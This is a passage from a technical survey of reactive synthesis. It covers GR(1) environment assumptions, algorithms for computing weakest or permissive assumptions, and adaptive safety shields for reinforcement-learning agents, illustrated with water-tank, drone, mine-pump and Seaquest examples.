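Under the strict reading, the system in the example above cannot win by withholding grants. Granting every request in the next step is a safety guarantee, and the system would break it before the environment had made an illegal move. The strict reading can also expose a faulty specification. In another example from Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, the environment must keep a signal x on and make x equal to a second signal y infinitely often. The system must copy x to y at every step, but also turn y off infinitely often. Under the plain implication, the system wins by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks its copying rule from the beginning, but x and y are never equal, so the environment fails too. Under the strict reading, the specification is unrealizable, so the engineer learns that its guarantees cannot be met.

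The strict reading fails after a small change to the grant example. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues replace the guarantee of a grant in the next step with one of a grant eventually. A system that never grants anything then breaks no rule at any particular step, while the environment still cannot legally send a second request. The robot that blocks the maze wins for the same reason, since standing still violates no safety guarantee. The strict reading does not help with the 101st plane either, because the system's transition rules no longer apply once the environment has broken one of its own rules.

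Another remedy is to use only assumptions that the environment can satisfy no matter what the system does. D'Ippolito, Braberman, Piterman and Uchitel proposed this guideline in 2013. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues explain how to check it by swapping the roles of the two players and testing whether the environment can enforce the assumptions against every system. But they call the condition rather strong. In their grant example, the environment must not repeat a request, so it depends on the system to grant it. The guideline therefore rejects the specification, although a good system for it exists.

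An engineer can sometimes rewrite such an assumption. In the grant example, she could assume that infinitely often there is either a new request or an earlier one not yet granted. The environment can always satisfy this by sending a request whenever none is pending. If the system never grants anything, a request stays pending forever, so the assumption holds and the system has violated its guarantee. GR(1) can express this assumption because Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues allow conditions about the past and translate them into small automata that run alongside the game.

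This remedy also fails in the airplane example. Airlines can keep the number of arriving planes below 100 whatever the control system does, so the assumption passes the test. But a 101st plane may still arrive, and the control system then has no obligations.

Majumdar and colleagues leave the assumptions unchanged and restrict the system instead. Their non-conflicting condition requires that, after every finite history the system's strategy can produce, the environment still has some continuation that satisfies its liveness assumptions. The system that withholds grants violates this condition after the first request, and the blocking robot violates it as soon as it parks for good. The robot that lets the other one pass satisfies it. The condition is weaker than the 2013 guideline because the environment needs a way to satisfy its assumptions against this one system rather than every possible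 system.

No change to the GR(1) formula can express the non-conflicting condition, because a formula is evaluated on a single run, and the condition also depends on what else the environment could have done along the way. A run in which the second robot never reaches its corner is acceptable unless the system made it impossible for the robot to get there. Majumdar and colleagues therefore change the algorithm. Their version needs four nested repetitions instead of three, but they show that its running time still grows only with the square of the number of states. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also synthesize systems that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption. These methods stop a system from causing violations, but they do not specify what it should do when the environment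 breaks an assumption by itself, as it does when the 101st plane arrives.

One can handle that case by ranking the outcomes of a run instead of dividing them into success and failure. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues discuss three such rankings, which the table applies to the coach's match. Only the order within each column matters.

| Outcome | Plain implication | Higher value for guarantees | Cooperative |
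|---|---|---|---|
| The team wins and nobody is injured | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The team wins although a player is injured | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| The team loses after a player is injured | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The team loses and nobody is injured | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

When guarantees have a higher value, a system gains by meeting them even after an assumption has failed. The flight control system would gain by handling the 101 planes if it could. With this ranking, the tank's shield would keep enforcing its rules after the surge.

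This ranking still fails when no strategy can ensure that the system meets its guarantees. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues note that the flight control system may be able to handle far more than 100 planes unless all of them signal an emergency at once. A worst-case method assumes that they will. Every strategy then has the value 1, so a system that serves no planes ranks equally with one that tries to serve them. Some methods grade violations more finely, for example by counting the steps in which a guarantee fails, but Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues point out that these also optimise only for the worst case.

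The ranking does not stop the coach from injuring a player either. If the teams are evenly matched, an honest coach may lose with a healthy team, an outcome with value 0. A coach who injures a player gets at least 1, so a method that maximises the worst outcome chooses the injury. Giving a higher value to guarantees prevents sabotage only if the system can enforce the guarantees without sabotage.

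The cooperative ranking places losing with a healthy team above losing after an injury, so an injury no longer protects the coach. But losing with a healthy team is the only outcome the contract forbids, so correctness and cooperation conflict when the coach cannot be sure of winning. In that case, no strategy both guarantees a win when nobody is injured and never causes an injury, so the honest course is to refuse the contract. Similarly, a synthesis method that requires both goals reports that no system exists.

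The remaining option is to use a strategy that might fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues review work by Marco Faella, who studied what a system should do in states where it cannot force a win. He recommends avoiding dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment that the other does, and against at least one more. In cell 4A of the drone grid, flying east always ends in a crash, while flying north fails only if the wind diverts the drone there or later. The two moves are equally bad in the worst case, but under Faella's rule the drone should fly north, although no shield can guarantee that it survives.

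*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) orders systems by how much they depend on the environment's help to satisfy the assumptions and guarantees. At the highest level, the system enforces both by itself. At a lower level, it can enforce neither, but the system and the environment together can satisfy both. For example, the coach of an evenly matched team cannot rule out an injury or a defeat, but the team can still win with healthy players as long as the coach does not injure anyone. The method looks for a system at the highest level that the specification allows.

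## Can the weakest sufficient assumption be computed?

An engineer who writes assumptions by hand may choose one that does not help or is stronger than necessary. An algorithm can instead compute an assumption that repairs the unrealizable specification. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) defines the task as finding, for a specification φ that no system can satisfy against every environment, an assumption ψ that makes ψ → φ realizable. The assumption should restrict only the environment, and as little as possible.

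For safety specifications, a fast algorithm can compute a weakest sufficient assumption. This assumption is unique if it must be sufficient from every state where the specification can still be satisfied. In general, there may be several or even infinitely many weakest assumptions, and finding the smallest one can be computationally hard.

The assumption ψ must restrict only the environment, so that the system cannot win vacuously by breaking it. Chatterjee and colleagues express this requirement as the condition that the environment can satisfy ψ whatever the system does, which D'Ippolito and colleagues later recommended as a guideline.

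### Six assumptions for one specification

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the search with a simplified hardware specification. The environment sends requests and cancellations, and the system sends grants. The system must answer every request with a grant at some later step, but it must not send a grant in the step after a cancellation or another grant. If the environment cancels at every step, the system can never answer a request, so the specification is unrealizable. The table lists the assumptions they consider, where X means "at the next step".

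| Assumption | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | The environment never cancels | Sufficient, but the system can ignore cancellations altogether |
| GF ¬cancel | Infinitely many steps have no cancellation | Sufficient, but restricts the environment even when it sends no requests |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | At the step of each request or later, some step has no cancellation | Not sufficient |
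| G(req → XF ¬cancel) | After each request, some later step has no cancellation | Sufficient |
| G(req → XF(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | After each request, some later step has no cancellation or has a grant | Sufficient and weaker |
| The same condition, but only until the system grants right after a cancellation or grant | The environment's duty ends once the system breaks its own rule | Sufficient and weaker still |

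The insufficient assumption differs from the one below it by a single X. In each step, the system sets its output before it reads the inputs. Suppose a request arrives in step 0 without a cancellation. If the system waits in step 1, the environment cancels from step 1 onwards, which blocks every later grant. If the system grants in step 1, the environment sends a second request in the same step, also without a cancellation, and cancels from step 2 onwards. The system cannot answer the second request in step 2, because it has just granted, and the cancellations block all later steps. In both cases, the assumption holds because no request coincides with a cancellation, but the system still fails.

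Under the strict reading of GR(1), the system no longer has to follow its rules once the environment has broken one of its own. The last assumption in the table reverses these roles, so the environment is no longer constrained once the system has broken a rule.

### Why there may be no single weakest assumption

One assumption is weaker than another if it allows every run that the other allows, and at least one more. The obvious goal is a sufficient assumption weaker than all other sufficient ones. Chatterjee and colleagues use two input signals to show that it need not exist. The system controls "out", the environment controls in₁ and in₂, and the specification is

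(out U in₁) ∨ (¬out U in₂),

where U means "until". The system must either keep "out" on until in₁ arrives or keep it off until in₂ arrives. If the environment is certain to send in₁ eventually, the system can keep "out" on. If it is certain to send in₂, the system can keep "out" off.

Suppose, however, that the environment is guaranteed only to send one of the two signals. The system has to set "out" in the first step, before it knows which signal will come. If it turns "out" on, the environment can wait a step and then send only in₂. If it leaves "out" off, the environment can send only in₁. A single weakest assumption would have to allow every run that satisfies either of the two sufficient assumptions, including these runs that defeat the system, so no such assumption exists.

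A drone that must fly through one of two valleys has the same problem. We can assume that the western valley is calm or assume that the eastern one is, and either assumption alone is enough. The weaker assumption that at least one of them is calm is not, because the drone has to choose before it knows which.

A game can even have infinitely many weakest sufficient assumptions. In an example from *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018), the system can wait for any number of rounds before it makes a move to which the environment has a reply that makes the system lose. For every number n, it is enough to assume that the environment does not give this reply after exactly n rounds of waiting, because the system can then wait n rounds and move. Each of these assumptions is as weak as possible.

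A weakest assumption can also restrict the system instead of the environment. In another example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the system must turn "out" on in the step after every "in", but never in two consecutive steps. The natural assumption is that "in" never arrives twice in a row. It is also sufficient, and weaker, to assume that either "in" never arrives twice in a row or the system at some point turns "out" on when "in" did not arrive in the step before. If the system ever does turn "out" on in this way, the assumption holds whatever the environment does, so the system would have to handle two consecutive "in" signals, which it cannot. It therefore has to keep "out" off unless "in" has just arrived, although the original specification does not require this.

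Brenguier explains that, for any strategy, the weakest assumption under which it succeeds is that either the specification holds or the system has not followed the strategy. Every weakest assumption has this form for some strategy, so adopting it largely commits the system to that strategy. Brenguier therefore also studies the weakest among the assumptions that the environment can enforce. These correspond to undominated strategies, which Faella recommends when no strategy is certain to win, and an algorithm can compute one in exponential time.

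### Forbidding only the fatal moves

Chatterjee and colleagues restrict only the environment's moves on the game graph, which avoids comparing sets of runs. For safety, they first compute the cooperative winning region, the set of states from which the system can stay safe if the environment helps. The computation starts with all safe states and repeatedly removes every state from which no move leads to a remaining state. A state where the environment moves therefore stays if at least one move leads to a remaining state, whereas in the ordinary safety game a single bad move is enough to remove it. The assumption then forbids exactly the environment moves that lead out of the region.

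This assumption is sufficient because the system always has a move that stays in the region, and the environment may no longer leave it. The environment can always comply because it also has a move that stays inside. All of the forbidden moves must be forbidden for the system to be safe from every state in the region, because each leads to a state from which a violation is certain even with the environment's help. The set of forbidden moves is therefore the unique smallest sufficient set, and the algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

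On the drone grid, where the wind can divert any move to the northeast, the cooperative winning region contains all sixteen cells west of the building, while the worst-case winning region contains only ten of them. For example, a drone in 4A survives if the wind doesn't divert it on three moves north.

Four environment moves lead out of this region. Three of them divert a drone into the building as it flies north from 4A, 4B or 4C. In the fourth, the wind does not divert a drone that flies east from 4D, and the drone hits the building in 5D. If diverted, it would end up safely in 5E, so the assumption oddly requires the wind to divert it.

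| Assumption about the wind | Cells from which the drone can stay safe | Moves that the shield permits, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 |
| It never diverts a drone flying north from 4C | 13 | 22 |
| It makes none of the four fatal moves | 16 | 29 |

The second row shows that one forbidden move is enough if the drone only needs to take off from 2A. Forbidding the wind to divert the drone as it leaves 2A, or as it flies north from 3B, would also be enough. But a flight can still end safely after either diversion. Chatterjee and colleagues call a safety assumption restrictive if it forbids a move that occurs in some safe run, and they rule such assumptions out.

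They also claim that every starting state has a unique smallest non-restrictive assumption. Brenguier refutes this with a small graph structured like the two valleys. The system chooses one of two moves, and the environment has a fatal answer to each. Forbidding either answer is enough, because the system can then choose the move that is now safe. Uniqueness returns if the system must also be safe from the two positions that follow its choice, because the assumption must then forbid both answers.

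### Fair moves and a hard minimisation problem

Some specifications also require the environment to do something eventually. For these, Chatterjee and colleagues label some of the environment's moves as fair. If a run visits a state infinitely often, the environment must make each fair move from that state infinitely often. For example, if opening a door is a fair move and a robot waits at the door infinitely often, the door must open for it infinitely often.

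Restricting the environment as little as possible means finding the fewest fair moves that suffice. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Their proof translates a logical puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to find truth values for n variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z". For each variable, the game has one environment state for "true" and one for "false", and both have a move to a goal that the system must visit infinitely often. The environment first chooses a variable or a clause. The system then picks one of the variable's two states, or the state for one of the clause's three terms.

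With only n fair moves, exactly one of each variable's two states must have a fair move to the goal, and this choice gives each variable a truth value. The system can succeed exactly when every clause contains a term whose state has a fair move, that is, when the truth values solve the puzzle.

A set from which no single move can be dropped is easier to find than the smallest set. The algorithm starts by declaring all environment moves fair, then drops one move at a time as long as the remaining ones suffice. The result may be larger than the smallest set, depending on the order of removal.

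To check whether a set suffices, the algorithm replaces the environment's choice in the affected states with a random draw. If a move has a fixed positive probability and the play reaches its state infinitely often, the move is taken infinitely often with probability one, so random draws behave like fair choices. For the goal of visiting certain states infinitely often, one check takes time quadratic in the size of the graph.

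Chatterjee and colleagues combine both steps, handling the forbidden moves first and then the fair ones. For the requests and cancellations, this gives an assumption weaker than the first two in the table and stronger than the last. They could not write it as a temporal-logic formula, so they drew it as an automaton, and a synthesis tool still built a working system from it.

For a shield that enforces only a safety specification, only the environment moves that the assumption forbids matter, because a liveness assumption that the environment can always satisfy never enlarges the shield's winning region.

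### Assumptions that keep every good run

Minimising the number of fair moves is hard, and the result can still exclude useful behaviour. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) gives up minimality and requires three other properties. An assumption is sufficient if it lets the system win from every state in the cooperative winning region. It is implementable if the environment can satisfy it from every state, whatever the system does. It is permissive if every run that satisfies the specification also satisfies the assumption.

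The third property matters when someone else is still designing the environment. In one of their examples, a component succeeds if the run eventually stays within two states, v₁ and v₂. Assuming that the other component keeps moving from v₁ to v₂ is sufficient, but it rules out staying in v₁ forever. The other component may have to stay there, and doing so would satisfy both components. The permissive assumption requires only that the other component eventually stop leaving the two states.

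Anand and colleagues build their assumptions from three templates:

- A safety template lists moves that the environment must never make. For safety specifications, these are the same forbidden moves as in the 2008 result, and computing them takes time at most quadratic in the number of states.
- A live-group template lists moves of which the environment must make at least one infinitely often, if the run keeps returning to the states where they are available.
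- A co-liveness template lists moves that the environment may make only finitely often.

Live groups can give a weaker assumption than fair moves. Suppose a robot must leave a room infinitely often, and the environment opens the left door, the right door or neither. A fair move must be tied to one door. If that is the left door, the assumption excludes runs in which the left door stays shut and the robot always leaves by the right one. A live group containing both doors excludes only the runs in which both eventually stay shut. Complex specifications may also need conditional live groups, which apply only if the run visits certain other states infinitely often.

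An adequate assumption built from these templates always exists, and the time to compute it grows at most with the fourth power of the number of states. Anand and colleagues compared their tool, SImPA, with GIST, an earlier tool based on forbidden and fair moves, which they reimplemented because the original was no longer available. They ran both tools on 230 games from the annual synthesis competition SYNTCOMP, with a time limit of one hour per game.

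| | SImPA | GIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 64.8 s | 1,079.0 s |
| Mean time without the games that hit the limit | 64.8 s | 209.2 s |
| Games that hit the limit | 0 | 59 |
| Games for which the tool produced no assumption | 0 | 20 |

SImPA was faster on every game. GIST's failures are partly a matter of expressiveness, since forbidden and fair moves cannot express "only finitely often".

In another test, SImPA took 0.01 seconds to compute an assumption for an arbiter that shares one resource between two clients. A standard hand-written assumption requires each client to keep its request up until the arbiter grants it and to give the resource back eventually. SImPA's assumption is similar but less restrictive. For instance, when one client is waiting while the other holds the resource, the hand-written assumption allows only one next step, in which the holder releases the resource and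 the other keeps waiting. SImPA's assumption requires only that this step happen eventually. GIST took 6.44 seconds, and its assumption excluded some successful runs.

### Counting the help a system needs

The cooperative winning region does not distinguish states where the system needs help once from states where it needs help a hundred times. *With a Little Help from Your Friends* (van den Bos and Stoelinga, 2023) studies games in which a player trying to reach a goal may play a Joker, which lets her choose her opponent's move as well as her own. It measures the help she needs by the number of Jokers she must play to reach the goal when the opponent otherwise does its best to stop her.

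The computation first collects all states from which she can force a visit to the goal without a Joker. It then adds every state from which some combination of moves leads into that set, because one Joker is enough there. Next, it adds the states from which she can force the game into the enlarged set, and it keeps alternating these two steps. A state needs as many Jokers as there have been Joker steps by the time it joins the set.

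If the drone's goal is to reach row E, it needs three Jokers from 4A, two from 4B or 3A, one from 4C, 3B or 2A, and none from the other ten cells. Cells that need the same number of Jokers can have different crash risks. The drone needs one Joker from both 4C and 2A, but if the wind diverts 5% of moves, the crash risk is 0.05 from 4C and 0.000125 from 2A. From 4C the drone crashes if the wind diverts its next move, whereas from 2A it crashes only if the wind diverts its next three moves.

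A drone cannot choose the wind's move, so van den Bos and Stoelinga also describe a strategy for games without real Jokers. The player makes her own half of the Joker move and hopes the opponent makes the other half. Van den Bos and Stoelinga used such strategies to generate software tests, which reached their goals more often and in fewer steps than random tests.

### Repairing one failure at a time

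When the system has no winning strategy, the environment has one, called a counterstrategy. An older method, counterstrategy-based refinement, computes the counterstrategy, adds an assumption that rules it out, and solves the game again, repeating until the specification becomes realizable.

When a drone flies north from 2A, the counterstrategy diverts it three times in a row, into the wall at 5D. Forbidding any one of these diversions prevents this crash, so the procedure has to choose one. In the request example, the counterstrategy is to cancel at every step. Both "the environment never cancels" and "the environment infinitely often refrains from cancelling" rule it out and make the specification realizable. The procedure therefore stops with whichever it tried first, although weaker assumptions exist. Anand and colleagues note that the automated methods they reviewed for repairing environment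 models do not provide permissive repairs.

### Conditions that wait for the plant

Every method so far fixes an assumption before anyone knows the actual environment. Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) postpone this choice in *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers*. They divide the surroundings into a plant, such as the robot's physics and the map of a building, and an external environment that remains unpredictable. They use only the specification to synthesize a controller that attaches a condition on the plant, called a prophecy, to each possible action.

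In the running example, the controller must match the plant's output at every step until the external environment switches a signal off. The controller cannot see the plant's output before it chooses its own, so no single controller works for all plants. The universal controller permits each output, "true" or "false", on the condition that the plant is about to output the same value. Once the engineer supplies a model of the plant, an algorithm checks these conditions and keeps only the actions whose conditions hold.

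Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that, for a safety specification and any plant on which some controller can satisfy it, a controller satisfies the specification if and only if it obeys the conditions. In the drone example, the universal controller permits the western route if the western valley is calm and the eastern route if the eastern one is, so nobody has to choose between two incomparable assumptions in advance. But it needs a plant model that shows which valley is calm.

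The complexity is doubly exponential in the size of the specification but only linear in the size of the plant. In tests with a robot that had to avoid both walls and a second robot, the method scaled much better with grid size than standard synthesis. On 68 competition benchmarks with small plants, it was about as fast as standard synthesis.

### A computed assumption is not evidence

These algorithms compute an assumption under which the specification can be met, but they don't check whether the real environment satisfies it. For safety specifications, the assumption can differ greatly from how the environment behaves. In the water tank, the environment can hold any safe level constant, whatever the valve does, so the cooperative winning region contains all levels from 1 to 99. The computed assumption forbids exactly the moves that overflow the tank or run it dry, which amounts to assuming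 that the water never reaches 0 or 100 litres.

This assumption is sufficient, implementable and permissive, but it is useless for a shield. A shield built on it would enforce only the rule that the valve hold each setting for three seconds, so the agent could open the valve at 99 litres and close it at 1 litre. The drone's shield would permit flying east from 4D, straight at the building, because the computed assumption guarantees a gust that carries the drone over the corner.

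The same happens whenever the main danger comes from the environment. The computed assumption rules out every environment move that makes a violation certain, so the shield blocks only actions after which even a helpful environment could not prevent a violation. The shield is hardly conservative, because the assumption excludes the danger the engineer built the shield to guard against.

The reply to this objection is that the assumption shows the designer what she is relying on. Chatterjee and colleagues mention uses that do not require it to be true, such as gaining insight into a specification, designing interfaces and generating test cases. An engineer who wants the drone to take off from 2A learns that its safety can rest on a single condition, that no wind diverts it on the flight north from 4C. She can measure the wind there or put up a screen. The assumption also requires the wind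 always to divert a drone flying east from 4D. She will reject that condition, and the drone can do without that move. She gets this benefit only if she reads the assumption before a synthesis tool uses it. Chatterjee and colleagues, however, consider the assumption's most important use to be correcting the specification so that synthesis succeeds.

The reply also depends on her being able to read the computed assumption. An assumption about four moves on a grid is easy to check, but the 2008 algorithm's assumption about cancellations is an automaton with no known formula. The prophecies of universal controllers are large tree automata, which accept or reject trees of possible futures. A follow-up paper, *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025), replaces them with short formulas learned from example plants.

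One of their examples is a scheduler that assigns tasks to two processors and must never overload either. From a plant that reports when a processor is busy, the algorithm learns the condition that the scheduler may use a processor only if the plant does not report it busy. A second plant reports "busy" only after an overload has occurred. The learned condition is easy to read and holds in this plant too, but the resulting controller causes an overload. A final check of the controller against the plant model finds the error, and the algorithm learns a new condition. The check works because the model shows how the second plant behaves, and it would miss the error if the model were wrong.

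How much the objection matters depends on who controls the environment. If the environment is another component under design, its engineers can adopt the assumption as a requirement. In *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023), for example, two robots' controllers exchange such assumptions as contracts. An assumption about the wind, which nobody controls, remains a hypothesis that needs evidence.

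Brenguier describes two ways to bring knowledge of the world into the computation. The designer can supply scenarios, which are behaviours that can occur in practice and that the finished system must handle. Scenarios narrow the choice among the many weakest assumptions, in one example to a single one. The designer can also start from an assumption she has reason to believe and let the algorithm weaken it. In Brenguier's example, a sender repeats each packet until it receives an acknowledgement. The designer assumes that the network never loses two packets in a row, and the algorithm weakens this to the assumption that the network does not lose every packet from some point on.

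Weakening an assumption in this way is safer than computing one from the specification alone. The weaker assumption holds in every run where the original holds, so if the designer was right about the network, the weaker assumption is also true.

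## What happens when the environment breaks an assumption?

Even a well-founded assumption can fail in operation. The classical shield then stops protecting the system, even if the violation is as harmless as the surge that raised the water in the tank from 50 to 53 litres. Engineers can build tolerance for such violations into the shield before deployment, or let the system rewrite its own specification after one occurs.

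### Tolerance built in before deployment

The simplest precaution is to delete every assumption that the shield doesn't need. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues expect this to work only rarely, because engineers usually add an assumption only when synthesis fails without it. But the assumption that somebody draws water infinitely often can be deleted, because it does not enlarge the tank's winning region. Ehlers and Raman add that an unnecessary assumption can be a sign that the guarantee it was meant to support is badly written.

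A necessary assumption may still be stronger than it has to be. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe a method by Topcu and others that weakens the safety assumptions of a GR(1) specification as far as the GR(1) form allows. In the tank, the limit of 2 litres per second matters only near the top, so the engineer can replace it with a rule that excludes only surges that would take the tank out of its winning region. The shield still permits the same actions, and the surge at 50 litres no longer breaks an assumption.

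An engineer can also add recovery transitions to a finished system. These specify how the system continues after a violation if it can still meet its guarantees once the environment behaves as assumed again. With them, the tank's shield continues from 53 litres. But recovery transitions do not change what the system does before a violation. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the highest permitted level, and nobody draws water. The level is 97 after two seconds, and a surge in the third second takes it to 100. Recovery transitions cannot prevent this overflow because the valve must stay open for three seconds.

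To survive that surge, the shield must forbid opening the valve at 93. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe a method by Ehlers and Topcu that plans for violations in this way. It builds *k-resilient* systems, which meet their guarantees as long as at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods long enough for the system to recover.

Suppose a surge adds 3 litres in one second and at least two normal seconds follow each surge. A shield that tolerates one surge at a time must allow for a rise of 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 litres while the valve stays open, so the opening threshold falls from 93 to 92. Allowing for a surge every second would lower it to 99 − 9 = 90. Tolerating isolated surges therefore makes the shield only slightly more conservative. If tolerating violations of one assumption makes the system less tolerant of violations of another, the method lists all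 the best compromises and the engineer chooses among them.

Sometimes a violated assumption makes the guarantees impossible to meet. In an example from Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, a system must grant two kinds of request immediately but never both at once, and it assumes that they never arrive together. If they do, the system has to break a guarantee. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) extends a synthesis tool to build systems in which finitely many violations of safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of safety guarantees. Since any violation could be the last, such a system has to return to correct behaviour after each one. In the example, it could ignore one of the two simultaneous requests and then continue normally.

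This solution works well when a broken guarantee means a skipped request. It works poorly for most shields, because they must prevent even a single collision or explosion.

### When no permitted action remains

A violation can also push the system out of the winning region, where no action is guaranteed to be safe. The shield then needs a fallback, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest options such as landing or taking the safest possible action. If the model has no probabilities, the engineer can still choose an action by avoiding dominated moves, as Faella recommends. For example, a drone that an unexpected gust has pushed from 3C to 4C should fly north, because flying east always ends in a crash.

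A fixed fallback such as landing has to work from whatever state the drone is in after the violation. The shield's proof does not cover this, so the engineer has to check it separately.

Another fallback is to hand control to a person. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe a controller by Li and others that asks a human operator to intervene when it may be unable to meet its specification. To warn the operator early enough without calling her unnecessarily, the controller computes the environment's counterstrategy in advance and monitors whether the real environment is following it.

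When the drone takes off from 2A, the counterstrategy diverts it three times in a row, into the wall at 5D. If the wind does not divert the first move north, the drone reaches 2B, which is in the winning region, and nobody has to intervene. If the wind does divert it, the drone reaches 3B and may crash in two more moves. An operator who needs two moves' notice gets the alarm at this point, but one who needs three must get it before take-off. If the wind diverts one move in twenty, at least 95% of these early alarms are unnecessary.

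### Repairing the specification during operation

These precautions do not help much if an assumption is wrong and the environment keeps breaking it. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) point out in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that the resilience defined by Ehlers and Topcu covers only a finite number of violations. If the violations may never stop, the specification has to change.

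The adaptive shield of Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues makes this change automatically while a learning agent is running. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a synthesis tool called Spectra builds a shield from a GR(1) specification.
2. At every step, a checker compares the environment's behaviour with the assumptions. If it finds a violation, the system pauses the agent.
3. A learner weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed run. It uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that fit given examples.
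4. Spectra tests whether the original guarantees are realizable under the weaker assumptions. If they are, it builds a new shield and the agent continues.
5. If they are not, Spectra produces a counterstrategy, and the learner weakens the guarantees so that this counterstrategy no longer violates them. This step repeats until the specification is realizable, and Spectra then builds the new shield.

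Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues introduced the repair procedure in *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (2023) and report that it found realizable specifications in almost all of their benchmark cases. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues connect it to a shield and a learning agent.

The repaired specification provably has four properties. Its assumptions allow the observed run and every run that the old assumptions allowed. Every run that satisfied the old guarantees also satisfies the new ones. Some system can satisfy the specification against every environment that meets its assumptions.

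They also conclude that the agent's current state lies in the new winning region, so that the agent can always continue safely, but this does not follow from the four properties. In the tank example, the model underestimates the maximum inflow as 1 litre per second, so the shield lets the agent open the valve at 96 litres. When the level reaches 98 litres a second later, the learner raises the limit to 2 litres per second. The new specification is realizable for a tank that starts at 50 litres, so the repair has all four properties. But the tank is now at 98 litres and will overflow if nobody draws water, because the valve cannot close in time. Realizability means that the system can win from its starting state, but the old shield may already have led it to a state from which it cannot win.

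### The mine pump

The mine pump must run after high water and be off after methane, so its specification assumes that the two never occur together. If both sensors raise the alarm at once, the checker reports the violation and the learner deletes the assumption. Spectra then finds that the guarantees are no longer realizable, because the two rules can conflict. The learner therefore weakens the high-water rule so that the pump has to run after high water only if there is no methane. The methane rule stays the same, and Spectra builds a shield for the new specification.

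This shield guarantees less than the old one. While the methane lasts, the pump stays off and the mine can fill with water. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues also tried a stronger specification, in which high water must always clear eventually. It was unrealizable because the methane might never go away, so they added the assumption that the air is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often, which gives the pump time to clear the water. They see it as an advantage that the realizability check exposes such hidden assumptions. But the checker cannot detect a violation of this liveness assumption and can only warn that the air has not been clear for two consecutive steps in a long time.

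The formulas do not show which of the two rules should give way. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues kept the methane rule because they assumed an explosion is the greater danger. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel make the same point by replacing the signals' names with letters. Without the names, neither repair is better than the other, so an algorithm should keep both repairs and let a person decide.

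Their own algorithm adds exceptions to rules instead of deleting them, and prefers repairs that keep the guarantees as strong as possible. For the mine pump, it produced a single specification, which they rank above both repairs that delete a rule, so they count this as a case where nobody needs to choose between repairs. The specification keeps the high-water rule and allows the pump to run after methane if high water and methane are both present at that moment. It also assumes that the two never coincide while the pump is running.

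A controller can satisfy this specification only by running the pump in methane, which is dangerous. Suppose high water and methane appear together and the controller leaves the pump off. The water may then fall while the methane stays, and in the next step one rule requires the pump to be on and the other requires it to be off. If the controller instead switches the pump on as soon as both appear, the assumption becomes false and the controller has no further obligations.

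One safeguard is to decide in advance what a repair may change. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) divides a robot's safety assumptions into those that describe the effects of its skills, which the repair may modify, and hard assumptions, which it may not. If the engineer protected the methane rule in the same way, no repair could add an exception to it.

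### How well the adaptive shield worked

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues trained agents for 200,000 steps in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincided, then tested them in one where the two could coincide. The reward is always negative because it consists of penalties for pumping, switching the pump and high water. Electricity prices vary, so pumping early can save money. For the learning agents, the table shows averages over ten training runs. A test counts as a success if the pump obeys the repaired rules throughout.

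| Mine pump | Success in training | Success in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Agent with a static shield for both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

Only the adaptive shield succeeded in both environments. Its agent's reward was about 2% lower than with the static shield, a difference that may be due to chance, since the standard errors were 7 and 10 points. The adaptive shield also replaced fewer of the agent's actions in the test than the static shield did, 19% compared with 40%. The fixed controller for the repaired specification was equally safe but got much less reward because it could not choose when to pump.

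The static shield failed because of its fallback. When high water and methane coincided, no action satisfied both rules, so the shield let the agent take any action. This happened only about 1% of the time, but in every test run the agent followed the high-water rule, which broke the methane rule. A static shield that switched the pump off then would also have satisfied the repaired rules. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues did not test such a shield, so the experiment does not show that repair is better than a well-chosen fallback. Repair has the advantage when nobody has foreseen the conflict.

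Agents trained with two methods that penalize violations without blocking actions obeyed the rules in training but in only about 1% of the tests.

The second experiment used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. In the specification, the submarine holds up to 64 units of oxygen and uses one per step under water. It changes depth by 4 units per step, down to a maximum of 92. In the test, the oxygen drained twice as fast once it had fallen to 48 units.

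The repair removed the assumption that the faster drain never starts at this point. This made the specification unrealizable, so the repair also removed the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels, 68 and 92. It kept the rule that the oxygen must never run out. The two removed goals conflict with that rule because the specification treats the faster drain as permanent. A dive to 68 takes 17 steps down and 17 up, which at two units per step uses more than 64 units. A dive to 44, the next level up, uses at most 44.

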